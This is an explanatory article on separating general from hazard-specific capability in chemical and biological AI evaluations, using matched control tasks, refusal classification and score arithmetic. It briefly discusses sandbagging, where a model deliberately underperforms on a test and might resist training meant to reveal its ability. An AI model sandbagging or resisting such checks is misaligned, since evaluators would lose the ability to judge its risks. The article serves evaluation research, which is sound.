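# Separating general capability from hazardous capability in chemical and biological AI evaluations

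## What a low score on a hazardous task can mean

Chemical and biological capability evaluations test how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm with a chemical or biological agent. The models tested are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers usually run the tests before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. In an early paper on the subject, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that building a general-purpose system tends to produce beneficial and harmful capabilities together, so developers need to find the harmful ones before they make decisions about training, release and security.

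Developers do much of this testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists publicly disclosed biological evaluations from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as from the British and American government AI institutes and outside groups such as SecureBio and RAND. At RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that models could manage initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which might lower the expertise needed to use them.

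The tests take several forms. Question sets count a model's right answers to written questions, often multiple-choice. Agent tasks give the model software tools and a piece of work to complete from start to finish. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) built a suite of these tasks, *ABC-Bench*, because models can increasingly do computer-based biology that used to require an experienced biologist. Human trials compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to measure uplift, which is how much access to the model improves what people achieve. In red-teaming, developers hire experts to probe a model freely and rate the help they get.

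Tests of hazardous capability stop short of the harm itself, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot succeeds in building a weapon. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that evaluators can instead check whether the chatbot helps that person pass a written test on the subject. The written test is a proxy task, a safer task that stands in for a dangerous one because evaluators expect success on the first to predict success on the second. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's testers used private tests of work that applies directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberately chosen stand-ins for them. In what follows, a hazardous task is any test task whose content bears on chemical or biological harm, directly or through a proxy.

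A low score on such tasks can support a rule-out claim, which is a claim, based on test results, that a model lacks a capability of concern. Safeguards depend on these claims. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 recorded that the company could not rule out the level of uplift it had set as a trigger for stricter protections, so it released the model under those protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, uses two thresholds. The company treats the model as having passed CB-1, which concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background in producing known kinds of weapon. It makes a rule-out claim about CB-2, judging that the model falls short of that threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

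Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the steps needed to argue from a low score that a model is unable to help someone cause a particular harm. A red team works out how someone could use the model to cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could do. The model must fail these tasks even after its developers train it on worked demonstrations, using a method that reliably brings out what it can do. It must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be roughly as good at finding plans as real attackers would be. A low score by itself shows only that the model failed the tasks, so every other step needs its own support.

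Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024), but failing one does not set an upper bound. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Five explanations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, notes that a reader may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, a weak attempt to elicit its abilities, or safeguards that nobody tested hard enough. The model's limits can be general or specific to the hazard, and the test itself can be defective. These five explanations have quite different consequences for risk.

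The most obvious explanation for a low score is weak general capability, meaning weakness across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding, following instructions and mainstream science. A model that loses track of long instructions or misreads a table of data will fail a hazardous task for the same reason that it fails harmless ones. It offers an attacker little help today, but this protection is temporary, because the next model may pass simply by being better at everything. Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and wrote in the model's July 2026 system card that any cyber skill probably reflected general capability gains. Cyber attacks rely largely on coding, so general gains may well carry over more strongly to them than to laboratory science.

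The CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1 rests partly on general weaknesses. Anthropic lists weak novel ideation, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of these is specific to chemical or biological weapons, and any developer would want to fix them for ordinary scientific users, so a rule-out claim based on them will not stay valid for long. Developers allow for this with a safety buffer. According to Shah and colleagues, they set an alert to trigger some distance before the threshold, measured in months or in the effective computing power used in training, so that they have time to prepare safeguards.

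Other models may fail because they lack risk-specific capability, the knowledge or skill that matters for chemical or biological harm and that general capability does not by itself supply. Such a model may reason well and know a lot of textbook biology but lack the practical know-how that specialists in a hazardous field learn in the lab. Present risk is again low, but an ordinary upgrade would not necessarily change that much, because a model can reason better and still lack the same knowledge. New training data could fill the gap, as could a user who supplies the missing documents. Clymer and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model that keeps learning from conversations with biology professors might infer steps it had not known before.

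Clear cases of a generally strong model being weak at hazardous tasks are hard to find. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, describes Opus 5 as strong across the board but weaker at cyber attack and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. The biological weakness is hard to see in Anthropic's later figures for one virology test that uses images. Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, but on an older implementation of the same test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. The opposite mismatch, which is more worrying, is also possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous capabilities in some areas while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

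Refusals and filters can also produce low scores. In a refusal, the model itself declines the request. A provider filter is a separate safeguard that blocks a request before the model runs or an answer afterward. Either can turn a correct answer into a zero. The score then measures the safeguard, and the risk depends on whether the safeguard holds. It may not hold for long if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) become public or someone steals them, because further training can easily remove refusals, as Shah and colleagues report. The score could also rise sharply after an upgrade only because the developer had relaxed its refusal policy.

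Anthropic found its red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests prone to what it calls "refusal-based underperformance", and took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which had not been trained to refuse. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Refusals can also affect harmless work, since the legitimate research tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) often contain language from virology or toxicology that may trigger a keyword-based safeguard.

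Evaluators also can't infer how cautiously a model will behave from its general ability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied eight models operating phones and found that ordinary task success correlated only weakly (0.239) with the rate of safe choices at risky moments. The sample is small and operating a phone is very different from biological work, but the result fits the view that ability and caution are separate properties and need to be measured separately.

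A low score can also result from poor elicitation. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues cite work in which techniques including tool use and step-by-step reasoning improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. If poor elicitation explains a low score on a hazardous task, the model is already more dangerous than it looks, because someone could find a better way to use the version already on the market. How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation remains an open question, since there is always some further way to improve a result.

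Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, is another case where the ability exists but the test fails to bring it out. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on demonstrations of the proxy task and seeing whether its score jumps. They concede that this check can fail because the demonstrations may be too few or may show one method when the model would have succeeded by another, and because a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1.

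The last possibility is that the test is faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) offers a useful standard called internal validity, which requires that high-scoring agents are capable and low-scoring agents are not. Anthropic's automated test on the screening of DNA orders probably falls short of this standard. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for only 1 of 10 targets, whereas even the company's "low concern" mark required all 10. Anthropic does not rely on this apparently reassuring result, because the automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. The company intends to retire the test. The same model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable capability, so the DNA result alone would have been misleading.

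A low score from a faulty test provides almost no evidence about present risk. It is an equally poor guide to future risk, since a stronger model may keep failing because of the same fault. Outsiders will often struggle to spot the fault. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that the meaning of evaluation results depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit or document poorly.

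### Attempts and accuracy

Some simple arithmetic separates refusal from the other explanations. Let S be the score on a test when refusals count as failures. Let A be the share of items that the model attempts, and C the share of attempted items that it answers correctly. Then

S = A × C

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. One attempts all 100 and gets 20 right, so its attempt rate (A) is 100%, its accuracy on attempted questions (C) is 20% and its overall score (S) is 20%. The other attempts only 25 and also gets 20 right, so its A is 25%, its C is 80% and its S is again 20%.

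Both models score 20%, but one attempted every question and got four out of five wrong, while the other refused most questions and got four out of five right among those it answered. Removing the refusals would leave the first model's score unchanged but could raise the second's towards 80%. That projection assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the answered ones, which may be false because a model might refuse the most hazardous questions first, and those might also be the most difficult. Still, it would be reckless to rule out hazardous capability based on the second model's 20%.

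So evaluators should report A and C as well as S. C is still hard to interpret, because it reflects several factors. Poor elicitation and faulty marking both lower it. So does sandbagging by deliberately giving wrong answers, since those answers count as attempts. Even without these problems, C combines general capability with risk-specific capability.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every question needs one general step, such as reading a data table correctly, and one piece of risk-specific knowledge. A model manages the general step with probability G and has the specific knowledge with probability R. If the two are independent, the share of attempted questions it gets right is C = G × R. A model with G at 25% and R at 80% gets 20% of its attempted questions right, as does a model with G at 80% and R at 25%. If both attempt every question, they have identical values of A, C and S.

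If an upgrade raises G to 90% in each model and leaves R unchanged, accuracy rises from 20% to 72% in the model that was weak in general, but only from 20% to 22.5% in the model that lacked the specific knowledge. The 22.5% is probably too low, because real skills are not independent in this way, and a model that reasons better can sometimes deduce what it wasn't taught. Still, the two models clearly call for different decisions, and an evaluator can't determine which one is being tested through any amount of work on A and C. That requires a separate measurement of G, for example from a control task, which needs the same general skills as the hazardous task but has a harmless output.

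## Control tasks with harmless outputs

A control task supplies that measurement. If a model fails both the hazardous task and its control, weak general capability could be the cause. If it fails only the hazardous task, that explanation becomes much less likely, and evaluators can look for a cause specific to the hazard. The comparison works best with a matched pair, two tasks that differ, as far as possible, only in their hazardous content.

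Psychologists face a similar problem. People with schizophrenia do worse than healthy volunteers on nearly all tasks, according to *Windows to the soul*, an article on vision research into the condition. A low score on a memory test therefore does not show a specific memory problem, because the patient might have done just as badly on any other test. Researchers call this a "generalized deficit" and have to control for it before claiming a specific one.

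### Building a matched pair

Evaluators start by listing the skills and knowledge the hazardous task requires. Suppose the task asks a model to work out why a laboratory procedure with a dangerous pathogen failed. The model has to follow a long protocol, keep track of quantities, read a table of results, know how such procedures usually go wrong, and know what is specific to that pathogen. Only the knowledge of the pathogen is risk-specific, so a good control task requires everything else.

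Records of failed attempts help to fill gaps in such a list. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents on malicious requests such as fraud and harassment, then read the logs to understand why GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model tended to invent details, called several tools at once when one depended on another's result, and sometimes used a tool once when the job needed it several times. These problems are unrelated to harm, and an evaluator writing a list from scratch might well omit them.

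Next, evaluators replace the hazardous content with harmless content of the same kind. In the laboratory example, they swap the pathogen for a harmless microbe and keep the cause of the failure about as hard to find. For *AgentHarm*, an early example, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories and rewrote each as a benign task on the same topic. In one pair, the malicious task is to order a forged passport from someone on the dark web, and the benign task is to email a consulate about a lost passport. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 101 of these pairs.

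The replacement can be very small. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-operating agents on errands in which two facts look harmless separately but are dangerous together. In one errand, the agent books a hot tub at 40 °C for a client who, according to her record, is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The benign version lowers the temperature to 32 °C, which makes the booking safe.

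Neither of these benchmarks tests chemical or biological skill. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a closer example, with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set asks the same design questions about a human protein with no biosecurity flag, one from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly controlled agent or a toxin. The benchmark measures whether models refuse, not whether their designs would work, but capability tests could use prompt sets built the same way.

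A control task should change the content of the hazardous task and keep everything else the same, including the format, length, tools and grading. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' published examples, the malicious and benign versions share a grading function, and one harassment pair also keeps the same six tools. Weidener and colleagues checked that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. The length check is fairly weak because a test on 47 prompts per level could miss a real difference.

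One of their published sets also shows how easily small, unintended differences arise between prompts. The harmless prompt asks for a design that binds its target at low-nanomolar strength, while the most sensitive prompt asks for tighter, sub-nanomolar binding. The two prompts also name different structure-prediction programs. These differences probably matter little for refusal rates, but in a capability test, the tighter binding requirement could make the hazardous item harder for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Zhou and colleagues guarded against such differences with automated checks on every task, and tested each check by planting the fault it should catch.

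The last step is to calibrate difficulty with human experts. The same experts should attempt both items in each pair, and they need to know the hazardous field, or their scores will partly reflect their ignorance of it. The drop in their scores from control to hazardous items then estimates how much harder the hazardous items are for someone with all the necessary skills. If the drop is large, evaluators should rewrite the pairs.

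Expert scores also help evaluators interpret low model scores. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* includes a 200-question test of practical troubleshooting in molecular biology. The median expert scored 33%, even though the experts answered questions relevant to their expertise. Without this baseline, a model that scored 33% would look weak.

### Graded controls

Evaluators need several controls, each closer to the hazardous task than the last, to find where a model's difficulties begin. The most distant might be a reasoning or coding problem that uses the same format and tools but involves no science. A model that fails this control has trouble with the general demands of the task, such as its format or tools. The next control could come from mainstream biology or chemistry, like the molecular biology test in Meta's report. The closest would apply the hazardous task's own techniques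 to a harmless target.

Suppose experts find all these sets and the hazardous set equally hard. One model scores 85% on reasoning, 80% on mainstream biology, 75% on the close technical match and 30% on the hazardous items. Most of the drop is between the last two sets, so the cause is probably specific to the hazardous content, although refusal is still possible. Another model scores 85%, 40%, 35% and 30% on the same sets. Its hazardous score is the same, but most of its drop is between reasoning and mainstream biology, and better general science training might well remove it.

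The close match is most useful for a model that scores 85%, 80%, 35% and 30%. This model is weak at the technique itself, perhaps because it handles some design software badly. An evaluator with only the mainstream biology test as a control would see a drop from 80% to 30% and wrongly attribute the whole 50-point drop to the hazard.

In *SEAM*, a control of this kind showed that agents' failure to act on safety facts was mostly a general failure to act on facts they had read on screen. Agents opened the pages with the relevant safety facts but often made the harmful booking anyway. Zhou and colleagues then ran a version with budget limits in place of safety limits. Agents were also poor at acting on what they had read in that version, and did somewhat worse than with safety limits.

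Evaluators can also vary difficulty within each set. Vision researchers do this by changing a property of the image, such as its contrast, and plotting performance against it. *Windows to the soul* explains that a shallow curve indicates inconsistent performance, which makes the estimate of a person's threshold unreliable. Similarly, a model's score may be unreliable if it fails easy items almost as often as hard ones, because the format, rather than a lack of knowledge, could be causing the failures.

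### Combining the two results

If evaluators set a pass mark for each task in advance, a matched pair has four possible outcomes.

| | Passes the hazardous task | Fails the hazardous task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the control** | The model has the skill that the task tests. This does not show that it could help someone cause harm outside the test. | General weakness is an unlikely explanation. This does not show that the model lacks risk-specific capability, because refusal, selective sandbagging or a harder hazardous item would give the same result. |
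| **Fails the control** | The model has the tested skill or has memorised the answers, and the control may be faulty or may have triggered refusals. This does not show that the model is weak in general. | Weak general capability, poor elicitation or a fault in both tests could be responsible. This does not show that the model lacks risk-specific capability. |

Even a pass on both the hazardous task and its harmless version needs careful interpretation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures hazardous chemistry knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. If a model fails both tasks, the hazardous task has not yet tested its risk-specific knowledge. This result is easier to misread than a pass on both, because a zero on a hazardous task looks reassuring.

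The benign tasks in *AgentHarm* help separate refusals from lack of capability. GPT-4o scored 48.4% on the malicious tasks and 89.9% on the benign ones. It refused 48.9% of the malicious tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest, so refusals account for essentially the whole gap. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 7.4% on the malicious tasks, refusing 75.5% of them and scoring 29.3% on the rest. It scored 39.7% on the benign tasks, so its low malicious score came from both refusals and limited capability on this type of task.

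Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the malicious tasks. It scored 91.0% on the rest, higher than its 82.0% on the benign tasks, probably because the few malicious tasks it accepted were not a random sample. *AgentHarm* mostly tests basic tool use and requires hardly any specialist knowledge, so its task pairs separate refusal from general weakness but provide little information about risk-specific capability.

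In *SEAM*, the agent does well by not completing the harmful errand, so an incapable agent can look like a careful one. At its high-effort setting, GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, but it looped until it reached the step limit in 93% of runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the low rate of harm to unfinished work, not refusal.

### A worked example

Comparing the scores themselves is better than applying a pass mark, which discards information. Suppose experts and two models attempt the same matched pairs, with no refusals.

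| | Control | Hazardous | Drop in points | Drop beyond experts, in points | Drop beyond experts, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 60% | 10 | – | – |
| Model X | 75% | 30% | 45 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Model Y | 25% | 15% | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

The hazardous items are somewhat harder even for experts, who lose 10 points. Model X loses 45, which is 45 − 10 = 35 points more than the experts. Model Y loses 10, the same as the experts, so its drop is no evidence of a specific weakness. Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences.

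Y is the safer model today, since it scores 15% on the hazardous tasks against X's 30%. But Y's weakness appears to be general, which the hazardous column alone doesn't show, so an ordinary upgrade would probably improve Y more than X.

Points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale. A model that scores 8% on the control cannot lose 10 points on the hazardous items, however little it knows about the hazard. Near the top, a fall from 98% to 96% is only 2 points, but it doubles the number of errors. Evaluators can reduce this problem by converting each score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

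L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the experts, L is 0.85 on the control and 0.41 on the hazardous items, a drop of 0.44. For X it falls from 1.10 to −0.85, a drop of 1.95, which is about 1.5 more than the experts' drop. For Y it falls from −1.10 to −1.73, a drop of 0.64, or about 0.2 more than the experts'. Applying the experts' drop to a model that scores 8% on the control gives a predicted score of about 5% on the hazardous items, which is at least possible. The fall from 98% to 96% is a drop of 0.71 in L, while a fall from 51% to 49% is a drop of only 0.08.

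Converting scores to log-odds doesn't add information missing from the test results. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so evaluators have to adjust the score slightly or, better, find items of more suitable difficulty. If a model gets 2 items right out of 100, one more lucky guess also shifts its log-odds considerably.

The choice of scale also depends on how skills are assumed to combine. If they multiply, as in the earlier formula C = G × R, it is natural to compare scores as ratios. Experts' score on the hazardous items is 86% of their control score (60 divided by 70), compared with 40% for X and 60% for Y, so Y has a specific weakness too. X shows a specific weakness on all three scales, but whether Y does depends on the scale. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results, and report the raw scores so that others can apply a different one.

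The small samples also make these results uncertain. With 100 items of each kind and independent answers from the model and the experts, the 95% margin of error on either model's extra drop is about 17 or 18 points. X's extra drop of 35 points clearly exceeds that margin, but Y could still have a specific weakness of more than 15 points. Analysing the results pair by pair would usually narrow the margin.

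### *ABC-Bench* as a partial case

*ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026, allows a rough version of this comparison with real biological tasks. Its three agent tasks all involve DNA assembly, a standard technique for joining short pieces of DNA into a longer sequence. In Fragment Design, the agent designs pieces that a company could manufacture and that would join correctly. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot to carry out the assembly. Screening Evasion, the plainly dual-use task, concerns the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders.

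Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task and collected 175 hours of work from human experts for comparison. The table gives the average score, including partial credit, with the refusal rate in brackets. The scores leave out refused samples.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 (0%) | 0.39 (0%) | 0.51 (0%) |
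| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | no score (90%) | 0.93 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | no score (100%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | no score (100%) | 0.90 (0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 (0%) | 0.78 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | no score (100%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1%) | 0.44 (1%) | 0.73 (0%) |
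| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing, scored 0.96 on the control task, Fragment Design, and 0.39 on Screening Evasion, a drop of 57 points. The experts dropped by 11 points, so the model's drop was 46 points larger. Neither refusal nor an inability to design pieces that assemble can explain this difference, though both would have been plausible explanations without the control.

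The 46-point difference does not establish a lack of risk-specific capability, because the tasks are not matched pairs. Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot draw on published protocols and public documentation, whereas Screening Evasion has no published protocol. Liu and colleagues attribute its weaker scores to the creative reasoning it needs, which is a general capability. Screening Evasion is also harder, because it includes the basic requirements of Fragment Design and adds more. Web search is available in Screening Evasion but not in Fragment Design. A proper match would be an equally novel sequence-design puzzle with a harmless output.

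The other models with scores on both tasks are harder to tell apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score drops 5 points more than the experts' does, Qwen3.5's drops 8 points more and Kimi K2.5's drops 20 points more. In log-odds, these extra drops are about 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Gemini's goes from the smallest to the largest because its control score of 0.94 is close to the maximum. The log-odds are only approximate because the tasks give partial credit. The expert averages are also imprecise, since they come from only 12 people on Fragment Design and 13 on Screening Evasion. If the two averages are independent, their standard errors of 0.12 and 0.07 imply a margin of about 27 points on the experts' drop, which is larger than all three models' extra drops.

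Two tasks can be about equally hard for experts but not for models. Experts scored 0.20 on Liquid Handling Robot and 0.22 on Screening Evasion, while Gemini scored 1.00 and 0.78, and Kimi scored 0.73 and 0.44. The coding format is a plausible reason for the difference. Biologists would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated tool or by hand, and several of them made programming errors in the test. They also worked from an earlier version of the prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that future baselines should let experts use their usual tools. That would measure the experts more fairly, but evaluators would still need to check separately that the paired tasks are similarly difficult for models.

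The comparison cannot be made for four of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every Screening Evasion sample, and Claude Opus 4 refused about 90%. All four scored at least 0.73 on Liquid Handling Robot, so they are clearly capable agents, but their ability on the hazardous task is unknown. Liu and colleagues state that every tested model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but their published scores can support this for only four models on Screening Evasion.

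### When the control is sensitive too

The main objection to matched controls is that the more closely a control resembles the hazardous task, the more informative it is, but also the more likely it is to trigger a refusal or be dangerous itself. For example, Fragment Design uses a routine laboratory technique, but three Claude models refused at least half of its samples.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* suggests that refusals of legitimate work are common. It tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. That comparison is loose because the two sets aren't matched task by task. Most of the refusals came from provider filters. With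 GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will attempt every harmless control.

Refusals on the control can distort the comparison. Suppose model X from the worked example refused 60% of the control items at random, and the evaluators counted these as failures. Its control score would fall from 75% to 30%, the same as its hazardous score. The 45-point drop would disappear, and X would appear to have weak general capability.

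Developers can avoid much of this by running both halves of each pair on a helpful-only model. Outside testers usually can't, so they need to count refusals separately on the control as well as on the hazardous task. Including some items that nobody would expect a model to refuse also helps. *RefusalBench* has a control category of bioinformatics scripting for this purpose, and a model that refuses those prompts is probably reacting to the topic of biology. One model's refusals are a poor guide to another's, since Weidener and colleagues found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models on identical prompts.

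The danger of the control itself is harder to address, because a task with a harmless output can still require a dangerous skill. Liu and colleagues propose tiered access even to the skills in Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot, since both could also help someone build a hazardous sequence. Evaluators can keep close controls private, as the *BioSecBench-Refusal* team did with all but two example tasks, but outsiders then can't check the matching. The danger justifies restricting access to close controls rather than omitting them. A sensible compromise is to publish the general reasoning and mainstream science controls in full and let a few trusted reviewers inspect the closest ones.

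### Measuring how similar two tasks are

If outsiders can't see the tasks, they need other evidence that a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes directly measuring how similar the two tasks are. The proposal is for proxy tasks in uplift studies, but much of it applies to controls.

In their example, experts rate each task on 18 dimensions. Four describe the thinking involved, such as complexity and time horizon, and six describe the knowledge needed, including biology, chemistry and programming. Four cover resources, such as tools and materials, and four cover risk, such as how detectable or reversible the outcome is. A formula weights the dimensions and combines the two sets of ratings into one similarity score.

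Besides similarity, Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on the proxy predicts performance on other tasks within a set range of similarity, before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about less similar, dangerous ones. The prediction has to hold for tasks that weren't used to fit it. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the new tasks.

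Their worked example compares a harmless protein-production task with a hazardous planning task. The two tasks' ratings differ by at most 0.2 on the 14 dimensions unrelated to risk and by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk dimensions, as they should in a matched pair. The similarity score is 0.78, which their model converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

These numbers are illustrative, and Vaccaro and colleagues say the details still need empirical validation. Some also need correcting. The correlation required in the appendix is only 0.25, lower than in the main text, and would account for about 6% of the variation in a simple linear prediction. With the example's parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula, as printed, also depends on the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight would halve the score.

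The requirement for out-of-sample prediction is the more useful half of the proposal, and evaluators could adopt it without the formula. They would have to change it for control tasks, because a control should predict only the part of a model's performance on the dangerous task that comes from general capability, while a proxy should predict all of it. Evaluators could therefore test a new control on harmless tasks that need the same general skills. If it can't predict scores on those tasks, they can't use it to attribute a low score on the dangerous task to anything specific to the hazard.

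## Separating refusal from inability

A zero on a hazardous task or its control may come from a wrong answer, a refusal, a filter that blocked the request or a program that crashed. To compare the two tasks reliably, evaluators need to classify what happened in every run before they calculate any scores.

### Classifying each run

Four classes cover nearly all runs.

| Class | What happened | How to treat it |
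|---|---|---|
| Provider filter | A separate safeguard blocked the request or the answer. | Ability is unknown. Report the number of blocks and the date of the test. |
| Model refusal | The model ran but declined, or gave only general background. | Ability is unknown. Report the number of refusals. |
| Technical failure | A crash, timeout or missing file left nothing to grade. | Run the item again. If it keeps failing, report it as missing. |
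| Real attempt | The model tried to do the task, well or badly. | Grade it. |

Even a real attempt can understate ability, since the elicitation may be poor or the model may be sandbagging.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* sorts its runs in two steps. A program first searches the full record of each run for the provider's block notice and sets aside software errors. A language model then reads the remaining records and marks those in which the agent itself declined. Filter blocks have to be identified first because a blocked run doesn't show what the model would have done. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and how the model would have responded to them is unknown. The model itself refused only 4% of the routine tasks, which is about 7% of those that the filter let through.

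Technical failures are easy to misclassify. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced nothing usable, and the team counted those runs as not blocked. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a refusal benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, instead counts an empty answer as a refusal if none of the model's reasoning can be recovered either. If 10% of runs were empty, the two conventions could give refusal rates 10 percentage points apart for the same model.

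A model's explanation doesn't establish whether it refused a task or was unable to do it, since "I can't help with that" could mean either. Weidener and colleagues give a separate code to responses in which a model claims that it cannot do a task, rather than that it should not. Evaluators shouldn't rely on such a claim, because a model may phrase a refusal as an inability. If a version of the same model without refusal training completes the task, the claim was probably a refusal.

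Partial answers cause more trouble than outright refusals, because a grader will mark whatever the model left out as an error, even if the omission was deliberate. Weidener and colleagues found that 15.8% of responses addressed the task but omitted substantive elements, with explicit caveats. The refusal rate across all models is 30.2% counting only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% counting partial answers and the few non-responses as well. On the most sensitive prompts, 9 of 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped. Evaluators can flag partial answers and report the score with and without them.

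Automatic refusal classifiers are good but imperfect. Marshall and colleagues use a jury of three small language models, which agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. Weidener and colleagues compared a simpler classifier that searches for set phrases with their own panel of judges on 150 responses. The two disagreed on four, all hedged refusals that the phrase search had missed. In a capability test, missed refusals like these would be counted as failed attempts, making the model look less capable.

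Evaluators should report filter blocks and model refusals separately because a provider can change its filter without changing the model. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and its filter, which had produced none of the refusals in the first run, produced almost all of them in the second. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these shifts as evidence that providers keep modifying their safeguards.

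Suppose that in both months Gemini correctly answered 75% of the prompts it attempted. With refusals counted as failures, its score would have fallen from 41% to 20%. Anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that the model had lost half its ability.

### Three ways to score the same test

After sorting the runs, evaluators must decide how to treat the refusals. For example, a model might refuse 60 of a test's 100 items and answer 30 of the other 40 correctly.

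| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 30 / 100 | 30% | How often someone who asks this version directly gets a correct answer |
| Leave refusals out | 30 / 40 | 75% | How accurate the model is on the items it attempts |
| Calculate bounds | 30 / 100 to (30 + 60) / 100 | 30% to 90% | What the model might score if it attempted everything |

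The lower bound assumes that the model would get every refused item wrong, and the upper bound assumes that it would get them all right. In the earlier notation, where A is the share of items attempted and C is the accuracy on those items, the bounds are

A × C and A × C + (1 − A)

The distance between them is 1 − A, the refusal rate. Adding more items of the same kind won't reduce it, because the model will refuse most of those too.

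All three results are correct, but they support different claims. Suppose a developer has decided that a score below 80% would rule out a capability of concern. Both 30% and 75% fall below that mark, yet the model might be able to score 90%, so the test can't rule out the capability. If the model had refused only 5 items and got 30 of the other 95 right, the bounds would be 30% and 35%, and the refusals would hardly matter. A low score is therefore reassuring mainly when the upper bound is also low.

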